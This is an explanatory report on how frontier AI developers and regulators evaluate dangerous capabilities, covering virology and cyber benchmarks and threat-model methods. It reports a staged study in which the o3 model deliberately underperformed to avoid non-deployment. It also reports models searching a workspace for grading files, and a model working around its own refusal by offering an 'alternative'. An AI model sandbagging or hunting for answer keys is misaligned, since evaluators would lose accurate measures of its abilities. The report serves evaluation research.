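In the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, xAI fell from fourth to seventh and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. The index grades six areas of company practice, so these changes are not evidence that designing evaluations from outcomes works better than designing them from benchmarks.

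### What the public rules ask for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter specifies four risks that signatories must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, a developer writes scenarios, tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be. The developer then compares the result with risk tiers that it defines at least partly by capability.

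The Code therefore calls for both designs, as well as open-ended testing, which may reveal abilities that nobody included in a scenario. But developers choose how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, so two companies can both comply even if their coverage is very different.

California's rules rely more on the companies' own documents. Large developers must publish a framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. The fines give companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vague. Everyone can see when a developer breaks a promise to stay below 1 in 20, but probably not when it breaks a promise to do "appropriate" testing.

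California also defines catastrophe far more broadly than OpenAI does. Its law covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A very bad ransomware attack on one hospital could conceivably meet that definition, though it would fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the Californian and European rules, uses a similarly low bar for harm. Its upper two cyber tiers and upper two biological tiers still largely repeat the High and Critical thresholds of the *Preparedness Framework*. If thresholds followed from the threat model, a much lower bar for harm should lower at least some of them. OpenAI may have concluded that the same abilities drive both smaller and larger disasters, but it doesn't make that argument in the document.

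The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a more strictly threat-based approach in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, voluntary guidance whose second draft appeared in January 2025. The guidance advises developers to start by identifying who might misuse a model and how, and to estimate the model's likely abilities before building it. Because it covers deliberate misuse, it gives little help with a model that causes harm on its own.

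The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, published their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. They analyse each risk by its deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability. In the hospital example, the environment might be a public chatbot with safeguards or a stolen copy without them. The threat source is the gang, and the enabling capability is writing exploits. If a model acted on its own, the threat source would be the model.

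Evaluators who use this scheme can't treat a high capability score as a complete account of risk. They also can't rely on an alarming attack scenario alone, because they have to specify what the model contributes. Anthropic takes a similar approach in its threshold for AI systems that could sabotage important work. It depends partly on how heavily people rely on a system and what the system can access, so a company could cross it by giving an existing model more responsibility.

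### Grading the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded 12 company frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. For each framework and criterion, they gave a score, their reasoning, quotations from the framework and suggestions for improvement.

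Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores aren't due only to impossible standards. That company would have scored 75% on governance, where companies can borrow committees and audits from older industries, but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risks, because ways to measure the risk from an AI model are harder to borrow.

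Two of the weaknesses are relevant to the choice of design. Most companies scored near zero for commitments to look for unknown risks, because they concentrated on predefined categories such as weapons and cyberattacks. All 12 scored below 25% for stating how much risk they would accept. The frameworks therefore depend on a list of predefined risks, which is the main weakness of threat-based design, but lack the measure of risk that is supposed to be its advantage.

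The researchers acknowledge that the grades have limits. They graded documents, so a careful company with a short framework would do badly, and they looked more at whether a commitment was present than at how good it was. All of them did the work at SaferAI, a nonprofit, and three co-wrote the earlier proposal they based the criteria on. A company loses marks if it disagrees with that proposal, for instance because it thinks numerical risk estimates are false precision. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have revised their frameworks since the study.

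### Anthropic's threshold for new weapons

Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear explanation. Anthropic does explain its revisions, so readers can follow one threshold through several versions.

In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. By early 2026, its higher chemical and biological threshold covered help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in company policies. Since May 2026, a model has met that threshold only if it can stand in for the scarce specialists whose expertise is the main barrier to developing new weapons, so that a well-resourced team could complete the whole process with its help, from designing an agent to using it.

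Anthropic (2026) says the revision was meant "to better track the threat model of concern", and ConductAtlas reports that the company considers it a clarification. There is a good case for calling it that, because the old wording didn't specify how much help counted, while the new wording identifies a bottleneck, so evaluators know what to look for.

But the new threshold also seems harder to reach. Suppose a model halves the time a team needs to develop a weapon, but the team still has to recruit a leading specialist. An evaluator could reasonably say that the model crosses the old threshold but not the new one. The revision therefore seems to improve the threat model while relaxing the requirement. Whether that is safe depends on whether specialist expertise is the main barrier. If money or laboratory time matters more, a model could greatly increase the danger without replacing any specialist.

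Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it rewrote the whole policy. It had committed to reducing the risks from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace.

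This relaxation responds to competition, not to new evidence about the threats. GovAI accepted it with reservations, arguing that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow. GovAI thinks whether the change does good depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond.

Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It had already promised to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models, instead of relying only on judgements about whether they had crossed the threshold.

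### How OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI's first framework had a category for persuasion. Its Critical threshold described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, saying that persuasion didn't fit its new criteria for severe harm and that many of the risks needed solutions across society. It said it would still ban the use of its products for political manipulation and investigate misuse.

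In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review on his blog, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that persuasion partly needs a response from society, but didn't think this excused OpenAI from tracking it. He also gave OpenAI's reasoning to the company's o3 model, and its answer included a recommendation to restore persuasion at least as a Research Category.

The suggestion is a good one, although a chatbot's opinion isn't much evidence. OpenAI created a lower tier, Research Categories, for abilities that don't meet its five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. A campaign that slowly turned millions of people against vaccines or elections might not meet the criterion that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, but it could still do great damage. Even if persuasion doesn't belong among the tracked categories, that doesn't explain why OpenAI also left it out of the Research Categories.

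The change relaxed OpenAI's framework because it came from a narrower definition of the harms that count, even if OpenAI applied its new rule consistently. OpenAI did not argue that its models had become less persuasive. Meta's criteria similarly exclude gradual harms from its framework, and Meta says it deals with them through other processes.

The EU's Code later brought the subject back by specifying harmful manipulation as a risk. OpenAI lists it in the *Frontier Governance Framework* but calls its approach "exploratory". It sets out no tiers for manipulation and doesn't yet estimate the probability or severity of harm from it, though it does both for the other three risks. OpenAI thinks monitoring models after release is a better way to catch influence operations than testing models beforehand. That may be right, since a campaign's success depends on its audience and how far it spreads,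 but monitoring can only find a campaign once someone has started it.

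## What tests of general abilities show

Most thresholds in company frameworks describe something a model can do, so developers need to measure that ability. They usually start with question sets and skill benchmarks, which give every model the same tasks and mark the results by a fixed rule. These tests are the purest form of capability-based design. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, considers benchmarks the only kind of evaluation whose results are easy to compare numerically across companies and over time.

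### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics, built the Virology Capabilities Test to measure how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work. A typical question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists wrote more than 500 questions from their own lab experience. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who wrote them, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image.

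The questions cover methods useful for both beneficial and harmful research. SecureBio left out a small amount of material it judged too hazardous, and researchers use all of the remaining methods every day. SecureBio therefore stresses that the test measures troubleshooting skill rather than hazard as such.

In the current version, each question has four to ten statements. A model gets the point only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones, as Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains. This rule keeps scores low and can turn a fairly modest advantage on each statement into a large difference in score. Suppose a question has seven statements, and a virologist judges each one correctly 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, the virologist gets the whole question right only 21% of the time. Someone who judges each statement correctly 90% of the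 time gets it right 48% of the time.

Virologists averaged 22.1% when SecureBio gave them questions from the areas they said they knew best. In the first published results, OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. SecureBio suspects that models do well because the answers represent a consensus among several virologists. Models have learned from the whole field's writing, while each expert knows only part of the field. In a real laboratory, experts would ask colleagues for help, so a research group might do better than its members did alone.

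In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. In November, Reflection AI published results for 13 open-weight models, which no company can withdraw or monitor. The models answered the 107 text-only questions in a revised version of the test. The best of them, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%, far above the experts' 21.1%. The two sets of questions differ, so these figures don't show that GLM-5.2 is better at virology than GPT-5.5.

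### Capture-the-flag challenges

Capture-the-flag challenges are easier to mark, since a model either retrieves the hidden text or doesn't, but it is difficult to decide how hard each challenge is. The AI Security Institute (AISI) rates them by the level of human experience they call for. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a set of 70 tasks includes 18 for technical people with little security knowledge, 25 for apprentices with one to three years of experience, 19 for practitioners with three to ten, and 8 for experts with more than ten.

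In its first public report on trends, the AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models completed 50% of apprentice-level tasks, up from just over 10% in early 2024. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI later reported 68.6% for the same model when comparing it with GPT-5.5, so a gap of a few points between two models deserves little weight.

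The scoring rule also matters. AISI reports the average success rate over several attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that OpenAI has counted a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, a model scores 20% under the first rule and 93% under the second. The second rule is more informative about an attacker who can easily retry, while the first is more informative about one whom a security team will shut out after a single failure. Designers therefore make an assumption about the attacker when they choose a scoring rule, even if they never specify one.

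### Measuring ability by the clock

AISI also measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. It estimates how long a security expert would need for each task in its suite, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI's estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026. At the first rate, the length grows 2.8-fold in a year, and at the second, 5.9-fold. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model is left out. Software engineering results from METR, a research nonprofit, imply a similar rate, so the trend doesn't seem to be specific to AISI's tasks.

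GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview then beat both trends. At one doubling every 4.7 months, going from the 16 minutes of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to eight hours would take almost two years. Mythos Preview came out about half a year after Sonnet 4.5 and completed all six of AISI's longest tasks, each estimated at eight hours or more, on every attempt. (Sonnet 4.5 wasn't quite the leading cyber model of its time, which makes the jump look somewhat larger than it was.)

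AISI can still calculate a length for such models only because it limits them to 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per task. Without the limit, they succeed so often that their success rate doesn't drop to 80% at any task length in the suite.

Human working time is also an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for a model. When Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware, the model succeeded on 63% of the "Easy" challenges, 30% of the "Medium" ones and 39% of the "Hard" ones. An evaluator who stopped after the medium challenges would have underestimated its performance on the hard ones.

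### The Pattern Labs taxonomy

Irregular used to be called Pattern Labs, and its list of offensive cyber abilities is a good example of a design that starts from capabilities. The firm divides small, self-contained tasks into three areas:

- **Network attack simulation:** attacking a network of connected machines, where a typical skill is moving from one machine to the next.
- **Vulnerability research and exploitation:** finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks.
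- **Evasion:** avoiding detection by security tools.

A designer then has to decide how finely to divide each area. In guidance written at Pattern Labs, Gekker and colleagues point out that vulnerability research can count as one ability or as a separate ability for each type of flaw. A single broad category takes less work to test, but its average score can hide a dangerous strength. For example, a model that exploits every flaw in web applications and none in operating systems would score 50% on an even mixture of the two, even though it would always work for a criminal who only attacks web applications.

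The taxonomy helps designers check coverage. The gang attacking a hospital needs the second area to get in, the first to reach the patient records, and the third to stay unnoticed. A designer who had tested only exploits would see that the other two areas were untested. But none of the three areas obviously includes tricking a nurse into giving up a password, or collecting the ransom. Those gaps come from starting with technical hacking skills, and adding more tasks within the three areas wouldn't close them.

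Gekker and colleagues would give priority to the abilities on such a list that remove a bottleneck, cover the hardest part of the work, or let an attacker operate on a much larger scale. Picking these requires a threat model, so in practice the firm combines both designs.

GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of Irregular's 22 small tasks at least once, so the suite can measure very little further progress.

### Does general ability predict dangerous ability?

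The case for broad tests is strongest if scores on dangerous subjects mostly follow general ability. A developer could then use tests of reasoning and science to learn a lot about a model's dangers, including ones nobody has thought of. The Frontier Model Forum relies on this idea in describing how to compare a new model with one already judged safe. It recommends tests that correlate strongly with broader abilities, so that a developer needn't test exhaustively in every high-risk area.

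*Safetywashing* (2024) examined the same relationship in benchmarks that researchers had presented as measures of safety. For each of several dozen models, the study combined results on tests of abilities such as knowledge and reasoning into one general score. It then calculated how closely that score correlated with the models' results on each safety benchmark. Results on many of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with both general ability and the amount of computing used in training. A company could therefore train a larger model and present the resulting rise in its "safety" score as progress on safety.

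For a test of dangerous ability, a high correlation with a general test suggests that the general score already provides most of the warning and the specialised test adds little. But the correlation depends heavily on which models are included. Suppose three old models score 20, 22 and 24 on a general test and 14, 12 and 10 on a virology test, while three new models score 60, 62 and 64 on the general test and 54, 52 and 50 on the virology test. Across all six, the correlation is 0.99. Within each generation, though, the model with the best general score is the worst at virology, so the general test would mislead a developer choosing between the three new models.

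Results from 2026 look somewhat like this. Reflection AI compared its Beam model with 12 other open-weight models on several of SecureBio's tests:

| Test | Beam | Beam's rank | Best model | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work with dangerous human pathogens | 61.0% | 1 | Beam, 61.0% | 31% |
| Virology, text only | 52.0% | 3 (tied) | GLM-5.2, 56.4% | 21.1% |
| Molecular biology | 48.5% | 8 | Kimi K3, 59.3% | 33% |
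| Rare expert knowledge of biology | 37.9% | 8 | Kimi K3, 47.9% | 14% |
| DNA fragment design, using tools | 82.1% | 11 | Three models, 100% | Not given |

Some of these ranks depend on tiny differences. On the pathogen test, one percentage point, or one question in a hundred, separates the first five models. The comparison between Kimi K3 and Beam is more informative. Kimi K3 scores about 11 points higher on general molecular biology but slightly lower on virology, so a developer who used molecular biology scores to predict virology scores would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

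AISI found something similar in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 performs about as well on AISI's narrow tasks as the best models released four months earlier. It only matches a model released nearly seven months earlier on AISI's multi-step attack simulations, but AISI treats this as weaker evidence because there are few simulations.

A single general score can also hide a large difference between two models. Suppose an index is the plain average of ten benchmarks, one of which covers virology. If one model scores 18 points higher than another on virology and 2 points lower on each of the other nine, the two models tie on the index. A developer who saw only the index would have no reason to test either model more carefully than the other.

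One response is to build an index for each dangerous subject. SecureBio now publishes a combined biology score, calculated in the same way as Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, and Epoch has built a similar index for cybersecurity. A subject index can help identify a model that is unusually strong in biology for its general level. But like the general index, it averages over skills, so Beam would get a single biology score somewhere between its first place and its eleventh.

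General ability is a good guide to dangerous capabilities when a model is much weaker than the leading models. An older or smaller model that does worse at everything is unlikely to be the best at one dangerous task. For the strongest models of the same year, where the hardest release decisions arise, developers have to test the dangerous subject directly.

### When every model passes

A low virology score can help rule out many threats at once, but a high one doesn't establish danger, because someone using the model still needs equipment, materials and practical skill. Testing whether the model makes up for a lack of skill requires trials with people. SecureBio's tests appear in safety documents from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, but SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes how scores translate into real-world risk as "an open question".

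Benchmarks therefore become less useful for safety decisions as models improve. On the pathogen test, all 13 open-weight models scored between 48.3% and 61%, well above the human reference of 31%. Scores could still rise a lot, but a developer could not use a score in or above this range to claim that a model lacks expert-level knowledge.

The highest achievable score is often below 100% as well, because some tasks are faulty or impossible. ExploitGym, for example, contains 898 real software flaws, and models must use each one to run code of their choice. Its creators estimate that only 60–70% of the flaws allow this, so Epoch treats 65% as the maximum. A model that succeeded on 400 of them would have a raw score of 45%, which is 69% of the estimated maximum.

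New benchmarks also quickly become too easy. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), warned that evaluations meant to be hard for years "are saturated in months". In June 2026, Epoch listed ExploitBench among the new cyber benchmarks that could still distinguish between models. OpenAI later reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it.

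Developers have reacted in different ways when their tests could no longer rule out danger. As a precaution, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards before releasing Astra.

Reflection AI instead compared Beam with models that people could already download. Beam beat the human reference on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests, but Reflection rated its biological risk "Limited", partly because other open-weight models do about as well. This is a reasonable way to judge what one more model adds, but every developer can make the same argument by pointing to the model before it. Open-weight models could then become much more capable through a series of small steps, without any single release counting as a material increase in risk.

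Evaluators have mostly responded with harder tests. SecureBio has added tasks in which a model uses biological software, and AISI is adding active defences to its simulated networks. Harder tests may not stay hard for long either. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved its hardest simulation in every completed run, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

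### Scores that are too high or too low

A model's training data may include a test's answers or very similar tasks. Gekker and colleagues show how hard this problem is to avoid in a test of finding flaws. If a flaw was in the training data, the model may reproduce it from that data. If it wasn't, a model with internet access may look it up. Cutting off the internet prevents lookups but makes the test less realistic, since real attackers have internet access.

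GPT-6 Astra may be an example. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, the model's score fell from 100% to 39% when a benchmark was rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Familiarity with the old flaws could explain much of that drop, though the new ones may also be harder to exploit. Either way, the perfect score was a poor guide to how well the model would exploit unpublished flaws.

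Models can also look for the grading criteria during a test. While designing DNA fragments, Beam and another open-weight model, Inkling 1T, searched their workspace for files that might describe how Reflection would grade them. Neither found anything useful, and GLM-5.2 got a perfect score without searching and with almost no discussion of grading. The results therefore seem sound, but they would have been compromised if someone had carelessly left an answer file where the models could find it.

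Tests can also underestimate a model's abilities, which is more dangerous because it makes a capable model look safe. Refusals are a common cause. When SecureBio gave its pathogen test to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, the model refused more than 90% of the questions. Counting every refusal as a wrong answer would have given Opus 4 a very low score, even though it did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered. To correct for this, SecureBio also calculates a score from only the answered questions, but those may have been easier than the rest.

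A refusal doesn't always mean the model withheld help. In SecureBio's tests with biological software, GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task and then described an "alternative" that met many of the original task's criteria, which evaluators would have missed if they had only counted refusals.

Weak elicitation can hide an ability even when a model cooperates fully. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* describes a 2024 example in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of software flaws in the original test. With better supporting software, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. AISI saw a smaller effect in 2026. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 reliably solved five of the six longest tasks but not the sixth. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth on every attempt too.

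Finally, a model may do badly on purpose. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), a study by OpenAI with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes an example. While answering chemistry questions, the o3 model found a document stating that models that did too well would not be deployed, and it then deliberately got some of the questions wrong. The researchers had staged the situation, so the case doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary tests. Still, it undermines the main use of broad tests, which is to reassure developers when scores are low.

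Extra training can sometimes bring out an ability that a model is holding back, but it works best where people can supply examples of good performance. They can do so for known kinds of software flaw, but not for abilities beyond those of any human.

### How big a jump was Claude Mythos Preview?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a large improvement in the model's ability to find software flaws and to exploit them. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 did about as well on many cyber benchmarks. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and treated the two abilities separately.

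To measure how well models exploit flaws, Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain, but Epoch had no doubt that Mythos Preview was a major advance.

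Two things had misled the sceptics. Some early scores came from a preliminary version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5. Several benchmarks were also nearly saturated, so even the stronger final version could gain only a few points. The difference became clear on newer tests with more room for higher scores, including ExploitBench, ExploitGym and AISI's simulated attacks.

Epoch had no public benchmark for finding software flaws that was still hard enough, so it used the number of flaws that organisations reported. Across 21 notable organisations, serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Much of this rise may reflect spending rather than a leap in ability, because Anthropic had also promised companies up to $100 million in credits to search their software with the model. Earlier models might have found many of the same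 flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

Other evidence suggests that they could have. AISLE, a security startup, reported that even some small open models recognised several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it unprompted. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had already used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch takes this as a sign that earlier AI tools were already very good at the job. But curl may also have had few flaws left, in which case even a much better model would have found little.

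Epoch concluded that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Improvement was more likely in sorting them, since companies reported relatively few false alarms and Mythos Preview was better at judging which flaws were serious. That could matter a great deal to maintainers, who have to check each report by hand. Epoch's cyber index is built mostly from tests of exploitation and doesn't measure sorting directly.

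## What tests built from routes to harm show

A high score on a hacking or virology benchmark leaves open which attackers the model would help, and how much. Threat-based designers try to find out by starting from a route to harm. They usually work in five stages:

1. Choose an actor and an outcome, such as a criminal gang that wants to disable a hospital.
2. List the steps that the actor has to complete.
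3. Find the bottlenecks, using records of past attacks, expert estimates or both.
4. Write tasks that measure how much a model helps with those steps.
5. Turn the results into a change in risk.

Suppose the hospital gang's attack has five steps, with the invented chances of success below. The last column gives the gang's overall chance of success if a model made that step certain to succeed and did not change the others.

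| Step | Chance of success | Overall chance if this step were certain |
|---|---|---|
| Find a hospital with exposed software | 0.9 | 5.0% |
| Set up servers and rented ransomware | 0.8 | 5.7% |
| Break in | 0.1 | 45.4% |
| Reach the patient records | 0.7 | 6.5% |
| Lock the files | 0.9 | 5.0% |

Multiplying the five chances gives the gang an overall chance of success of about 0.045. A model that made the first step certain to succeed would raise this only to about 0.050. The bottleneck is the third step, the break-in, as in the simpler version of this attack. A model that raised the chance of a successful break-in from 0.1 to 0.5 would raise the overall chance fivefold, to about 0.227, even though the break-in would still fail half the time.

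The bottleneck can also change. If a later model lets the gang break in 95% of the time, reaching the records becomes the bottleneck, and further break-in tests reveal little about added risk.

### Which steps are expensive?

Google DeepMind's cyber framework is an attempt to find bottlenecks from evidence. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) started from more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's threat intelligence group. People had used AI to look up known software flaws, for example, or to make fraudulent business emails more persuasive. They then added data on past breaches and chose seven types of attack that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI: phishing, malware, denial of service (flooding a service until it fails), intercepting communications, attacks through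 previously unknown flaws, and two kinds of attack on websites.

They then recruited ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the cost of 13 major attacks, including the Stuxnet sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme and the 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service. Each expert took two attacks and estimated the working days and money each stage would require from a typical Google security expert without AI. A second expert reviewed each estimate or made a separate one. The researchers valued a year of work at $500,000 and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

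| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Studying the target | 7 | 19.2% |
| Building the malware or exploit | 9 | 35.9% |
| Delivering it | 4 | 8.3% |
| Exploiting the flaw | 4 | 9.8% |
| Installing a lasting foothold | 2 | 3.2% |
| Controlling the machines remotely | 3 | 6.4% |
| Stealing, spying or destroying | 5 | 17.6% |

The shares add up to about 100%, so they appear to be averages over all 13 attacks. Without one of those attacks, the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign, the average share for the stage in the last row falls to 11% and its average cost falls from $525,000 to $16,500.

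Cost also differs from the chance of success in the hospital example. A rich intelligence service may find a stage expensive but almost certain to work. A gang without an exploit developer may be unable to complete a stage that would take a Google expert two days. The survey is therefore better evidence about what slows down skilled attackers than about what stops unskilled ones.

The tests were 50 unpublished challenges from Pattern Labs (now Irregular) that matched the bottlenecks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an experimental Google model, solved 11 of them: both trivial ones, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. It solved 40% of the challenges about avoiding detection, 30% about writing malware, 11% about gathering information and 6% about exploiting flaws.

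If each challenge belongs to one group, these percentages correspond to 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16. One more success at gathering information would have doubled that group's rate. The model could run only 30 commands per challenge, which may have hidden some of its ability.

Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that AI at the time mainly helped them work faster and on a larger scale. They also found that evaluators had concentrated on exploiting flaws and neglected reconnaissance, evasion and keeping access to a network, and this finding has held up better. Evasion was already on Pattern Labs' list of abilities, so a designer could have noticed it without a threat model, but following attacks from beginning to end gave evaluators a reason to test it.

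The researchers meant to finish with a "cost differential score" showing how much cheaper a model makes an attack. They published success rates and a chart of potential savings, but no measured savings, so their fifth stage is incomplete.

### Mapping a biological attack

Cybersecurity experts can draw on thousands of recorded attacks, but biological attacks are rare. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) therefore relies mostly on expert knowledge, and its first version is limited to bacteria.

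They object to benchmarks made of unconnected questions, because a model that answers only 25% of the questions correctly may still be dangerous if those answers together explain how to do one complete task. To vary one of their examples, suppose a benchmark has ten questions on each of ten steps of an attack. One model correctly answers four questions about every step and scores 40. Another correctly answers every question about five steps and none about the rest, and scores 50. The second model scores higher but gives an attacker no help with half of the steps.

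Ten biosecurity specialists reviewed and corrected a draft map of the steps in a biological attack. The final map has 9 categories and 27 narrower elements, from deciding to use a biological weapon to avoiding the authorities. The specialists then listed 117 tasks, marked each as essential or merely helpful, and recorded which ones depend on the attacker's aims or chosen route.

Next, seven specialists and eight people with little or no technical background in biology wrote 2,991 questions that an attacker might ask. The researchers included non-specialists because a novice and a state laboratory need different help. They removed questions that were duplicates, unclear or easy to answer without AI, which left 1,361.

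They also set aside questions that would apply to almost any terrorist attack, such as how to communicate secretly, and suggested using them in more general security tests. This avoids counting the same ability many times, but a biological attacker still has to communicate, and a developer that never runs the general tests won't measure whether its model can help with that.

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the project turned this map into a benchmark. The researchers collected over 7,000 candidate prompts from people working online, exercises in which people played attackers, and existing benchmarks. They kept 1,010 after removing duplicates, poor-quality prompts and those that did not indicate uplift over an ordinary web search.

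*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) reports the pilot, which tested an unnamed open model. Fifteen specialists rated 942 responses for accuracy, completeness and danger to the public, each from 0 to 10. They also rated how novel each response was and how likely a user would be to accept it.

The average response scored 7.3 for accuracy, 4.8 for completeness and 3.4 for danger. At the more cautious of two cutoffs, 87.7% of responses counted as accurate, but only 10.0% were accurate, complete and dangerous. A test that checked only accuracy would therefore have made the model look much more alarming. The researchers were worried that the model refused only 8% of prompts, after they had taken steps to reduce refusals, but they still judged its overall biological risk to be relatively low.

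Some of the published figures are inconsistent, though. Under a looser rule, which counts a response if it is either dangerous or both accurate and complete, the paper reports an overall rate of 47.6% but rates between 76% and 94% in each of the nine categories. An overall rate can't be lower than the rate in every category, so the paper must contain an error or have used two different rules.

The pilot also does not estimate an attacker's chances of success; its main results are percentages of prompts. If the dangerous 10% of responses all help with the hardest step, the model is a much greater threat than if they are scattered over steps that attackers can already manage. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biological benchmark for AI agents, recommends matching each task to a step so that evaluators can estimate a model's chance of completing the whole route. The pilot's prompts have the links to steps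 that such an estimate needs.

### From benchmark scores to the chance of each step

Murray, of SaferAI, and colleagues attempted this last stage for their nine kinds of cyberattack. They first estimated the risk when attackers get no significant help from AI, using crime data, case studies and expert review. They then used two existing skill benchmarks as inputs: Cybench, with 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench, with 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

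For each step, the researchers gave experts a benchmark task and told them to assume a model could do that task and all easier ones. The experts then estimated how likely an attacker with that model would be to complete the step. In the hospital example, they might decide that a model able to exploit a certain BountyBench flaw would raise the gang's chance of breaking in from 10% to 30%. The overall chance of success would then be 13.6%.

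Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. The experts then discussed their reasons with each other and estimated again. The researchers used a computer to repeatedly draw values from these ranges and combine them into a range for the expected damage per year.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 increased the estimated risk. Estimated risk was significantly higher still for a model that could do every task in both benchmarks. AI did not consistently favour either weak or strong attackers. It increased the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. Of the steps in an attack, it helped most with getting in, running malicious code and causing the final damage.

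The researchers chose only scenarios in which they expected AI to help noticeably, so the result for seven of nine scenarios doesn't show that AI makes most cyberattacks worse. They also advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

The weakest part of the method is the judgement that links a benchmark score to a real attack. Human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One expert estimated that a quantity would be a third as large with AI as without it, and another gave the same answer for every benchmark task, however hard.

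Human experts estimated only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business. For the others, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. In the ransomware scenario, which both estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but some of its quantities were up to 70% lower. The human estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. A developer that wanted a low figure could therefore get one by using simulated experts instead of human ones.

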